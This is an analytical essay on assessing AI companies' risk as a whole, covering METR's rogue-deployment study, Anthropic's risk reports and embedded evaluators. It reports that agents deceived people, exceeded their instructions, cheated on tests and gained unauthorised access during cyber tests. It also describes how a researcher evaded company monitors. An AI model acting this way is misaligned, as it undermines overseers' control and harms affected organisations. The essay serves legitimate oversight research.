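unnoticed failures = N × p × (1 − c × m)

Larkfield's research agent LK-11 runs 200 jobs in October and misbehaves in 2% of them. Larkfield monitors every job and catches 90% of the failures, so it should expect 0.4 unnoticed failures. The staff coding agent misbehaves in only 0.1% of sessions, but it runs 60,000 of them. Larkfield monitors half and catches 80% of the failures in that half, which leaves 36 unnoticed. The coding agent's failure rate is a twentieth of LK-11's, but it produces 90 times as many unnoticed failures. Monitoring all its sessions would cut its unnoticed failures from 36 to 12 without any change to the model.

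The formula does not account for severity. One missed case of sabotage in a training run could do more harm than 36 bad edits to company code, so the assessor should not rank the agents by this number alone.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a company-level assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the results on 19 May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly capabilities were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each one on what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

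METR mainly asked whether AI agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. That question excludes other risks, such as customers using a model to plan an attack. METR divided it into means, motive and opportunity.

To assess means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions.

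The evidence on motive came largely from real incidents, some of which the companies had reported to METR privately, and from cheating in METR's own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or appear to finish, the work. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks of models' inclinations or to staged demonstrations of misalignment.

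On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and got past the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. The strongest models needed to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, where monitors could read it, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors as the researcher did.

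METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, so the second conclusion should not be applied to models from the autumn.

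#### Who chose the models

The companies supplied the models, and METR's executive summary describes no independent check that these were the strongest ones. METR could look for inconsistencies that would justify questions, such as a company reporting rapid progress but sharing a model that scored below the company's own trend, or staff doing most of their work with a different model. An assessor with a complete register and the logs of computing jobs could choose the models directly.

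Timing makes the choice harder even for an honest company. Anthropic began using an early Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, in the second week of METR's period. A company in that position could share its strongest model on the first day and have a stronger one eight days later. Larkfield's assessor should therefore ask for the strongest model on both the first and last days, and for a list of everything that came into use in between.

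#### Exits and redactions

The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements but acknowledged the pilot's weaknesses. Any company could leave before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not disclose that it had taken part, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left. If companies with worse problems were more likely to leave, the published findings would make the industry look better than it is.

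Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR promised to mention a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and said that nothing important was missing apart from exceptions noted in the report. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to preserve working relationships. It avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, so the report does not rank their monitoring.

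METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its list of publications, *Updates*, includes no second round up to 5 November, but it also omits the May report, so this is weak evidence that none took place. The list does include work at single companies. In October, for example, METR reported that one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

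### Anthropic's August report

In its August 2026 risk report, which revealed Model 2, Anthropic tried to answer the same kind of question about itself. The report came out on 14 August, a month after its coverage date of 15 July.

The unreleased Model 2 was well ahead of the released Mythos 5 on the test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The older Mythos Preview also beat Mythos 5, by 54.8% to 50.3%, according to thezvi. So a company's newest release isn't necessarily its strongest research model. An assessor given only Mythos 5 would have underestimated both of the other models on this measure.

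In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to exist unnoticed. It then argues that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from problems that appear only in some situations. The argument mainly covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, and the separate discussion of all other models takes up about a page. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which may catch errors but is hardly an independent check.

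#### Incidents discovered late

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported. It had disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, each involving a Claude model that gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

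According to a follow-up letter to Anthropic from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest of these three incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure and eight days after the coverage date of 15 July. If the August report had included only what Anthropic knew on the coverage date, it would have omitted all three incidents. A coverage date should therefore exclude only events that happened after it, and the company should keep adding earlier events that it discovers before publication.

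Even that rule would not have been enough here. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. It described the fourth incident publicly on 9 September, almost four weeks after the risk report.

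The fourth incident is a good reason to assess companies as well as models. It involved an early variant, an outside partner's test and a faulty connection, so a safety test of the released Opus 4.6 could easily have missed it. Anthropic found it because an outside evaluator needed the transcripts.

#### Old coverage dates

Readers can learn about a model long after staff begin to use it, and outside reviews add further delay:

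| Document | Covers models or events up to | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | 16 March | 19 May | 64 days |
| Anthropic's August risk report | 15 July | 14 August | 30 days |
| METR's review of its misalignment section | 15 July | 20 October | 97 days |
| METR's review of its automated research section | 15 July | 5 November | 113 days |

thezvi comments that a one-month delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress of 14 points a year amounts to 4.3 points in 113 days. At twice that pace it would be 8.7 points, considerably more than the 5-point buffer in Larkfield's safety case.

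The same problem affected Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Its original review found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It published its original and updated reviews on 8 May. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using versions of the stronger Mythos Preview for more than ten weeks. Although METR's review was careful, it covered February's models and so could not establish how risky the company was in May.

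Companies could reduce this problem without rushing the main report. On publication day, Larkfield could add a list of every model that came into use after the coverage date, along with each model's permissions and two-hour screen results. The list would contain much less evidence than the report, but readers would know whether the report's main conclusions were already about an older generation of models.

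### METR's reviews of the August report

In October, METR looked at Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

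METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

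This reasoning makes it difficult to extend the verdict to newer models. If July's models were safe mostly because they couldn't do enough damage, each gain in ability weakens the argument, even if the safeguards stay the same. Anthropic had already released Opus 5.5 by the time the review appeared. Extending the verdict to that model would have required new evidence about its abilities or better evidence about the safeguards.

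METR had much more access when it next assessed whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that this included performance data on unreleased models, but that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR could therefore analyse the company's scores more freely than it could produce its own.

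METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main calculation gave a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The evidence for some acceleration seems fairly good, but the exact rate is uncertain and may differ for messier work without clear answers. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

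*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it listed which important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

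One reason to want an outside reader is the difference between the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but it gave readers little idea how close Anthropic's estimate was to 2 or how unsure the company was.

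In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought that these models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold that Anthropic's policy sets for automated research.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who depends on documents and models the company chooses may not know what to ask for. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. The two companies then announced quite different arrangements.

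Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

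OpenAI's arrangement consists of several smaller projects. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Transluce builds tools for examining AI behaviour, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Each assessor has an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

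| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risk assessments of the company's models and practices | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited access covering training, tests and internal deployment | On-site review of tests used after the first training run |

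Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether people could detect the relevant reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower review of how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Neither project is a general assessment of OpenAI's risk over a period, although their results could become part of one.

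Critics think OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the access he offered. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and thinks their work will be valuable. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to learn if the agreed scope hindered it.

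When a company has many variants, the scope of an assessment affects which ones the assessor finds out about. An assessor at Larkfield with access similar to an employee's could open the register, notice a heavily used agent that nobody had mentioned, and ask to test it. An assessor whose agreement covers only the tests of LK-04 might never learn that LK-11 exists. A narrow project can still answer its own question well, but the company has partly determined the findings by choosing that question.

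### Objections to company-level assessment

Cost is a real objection but probably not a decisive one. METR's study of research at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and covered one question at one company. Repeating it twice a year at four companies would take about 220 person-weeks, or roughly five people working full time. A full assessment would take several times as much work, plus the time of the companies' own staff. That is a small expense for companies of this size but a large one for a nonprofit, although METR reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. The shortage of people with the necessary skills may be harder to overcome. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

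Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious people, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Letting a trusted outsider see the evidence and publish a reasoned conclusion is better than complete secrecy or full disclosure. But the November redactions show how much information readers can still miss. A regulator with a right to see the unredacted evidence could check the conclusion without revealing that evidence to competitors.

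In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, so Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors makes the evaluators sound more independent than they are.

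METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study of research speed, apart from free use of its models, and the October terms removed the company's veto a month after Gyges wrote. METR has also criticised Anthropic's evidence repeatedly, which an evaluator that simply wanted to please the company would be unlikely to do. But METR agreed in both of its reviews of the August report that the risk was low, and outsiders can't easily tell a fair verdict from a lenient one when much of the evidence is secret. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could help with personal ties, but an assessor who can lose access still has a reason to be tactful. Using several assessors, funding them independently and giving them a legal right of access would deal with more of the problem.

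The remaining objection is that assessing the developer loses detail about individual models. A customer who wants to know whether LK-04 leaks private data will learn little from a judgement that Larkfield's total risk was low in October.

The two kinds of assessment can share evidence, however. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, and updated answers to the company questionnaire from its pilot, so it could interpret the model's results with some knowledge of how OpenAI worked. The terms were worse than in the pilot because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Larkfield could also use each company-level review to choose the next models for full tests. After October, the coding agent should be one of the first chosen, because half of its sessions went unmonitored.
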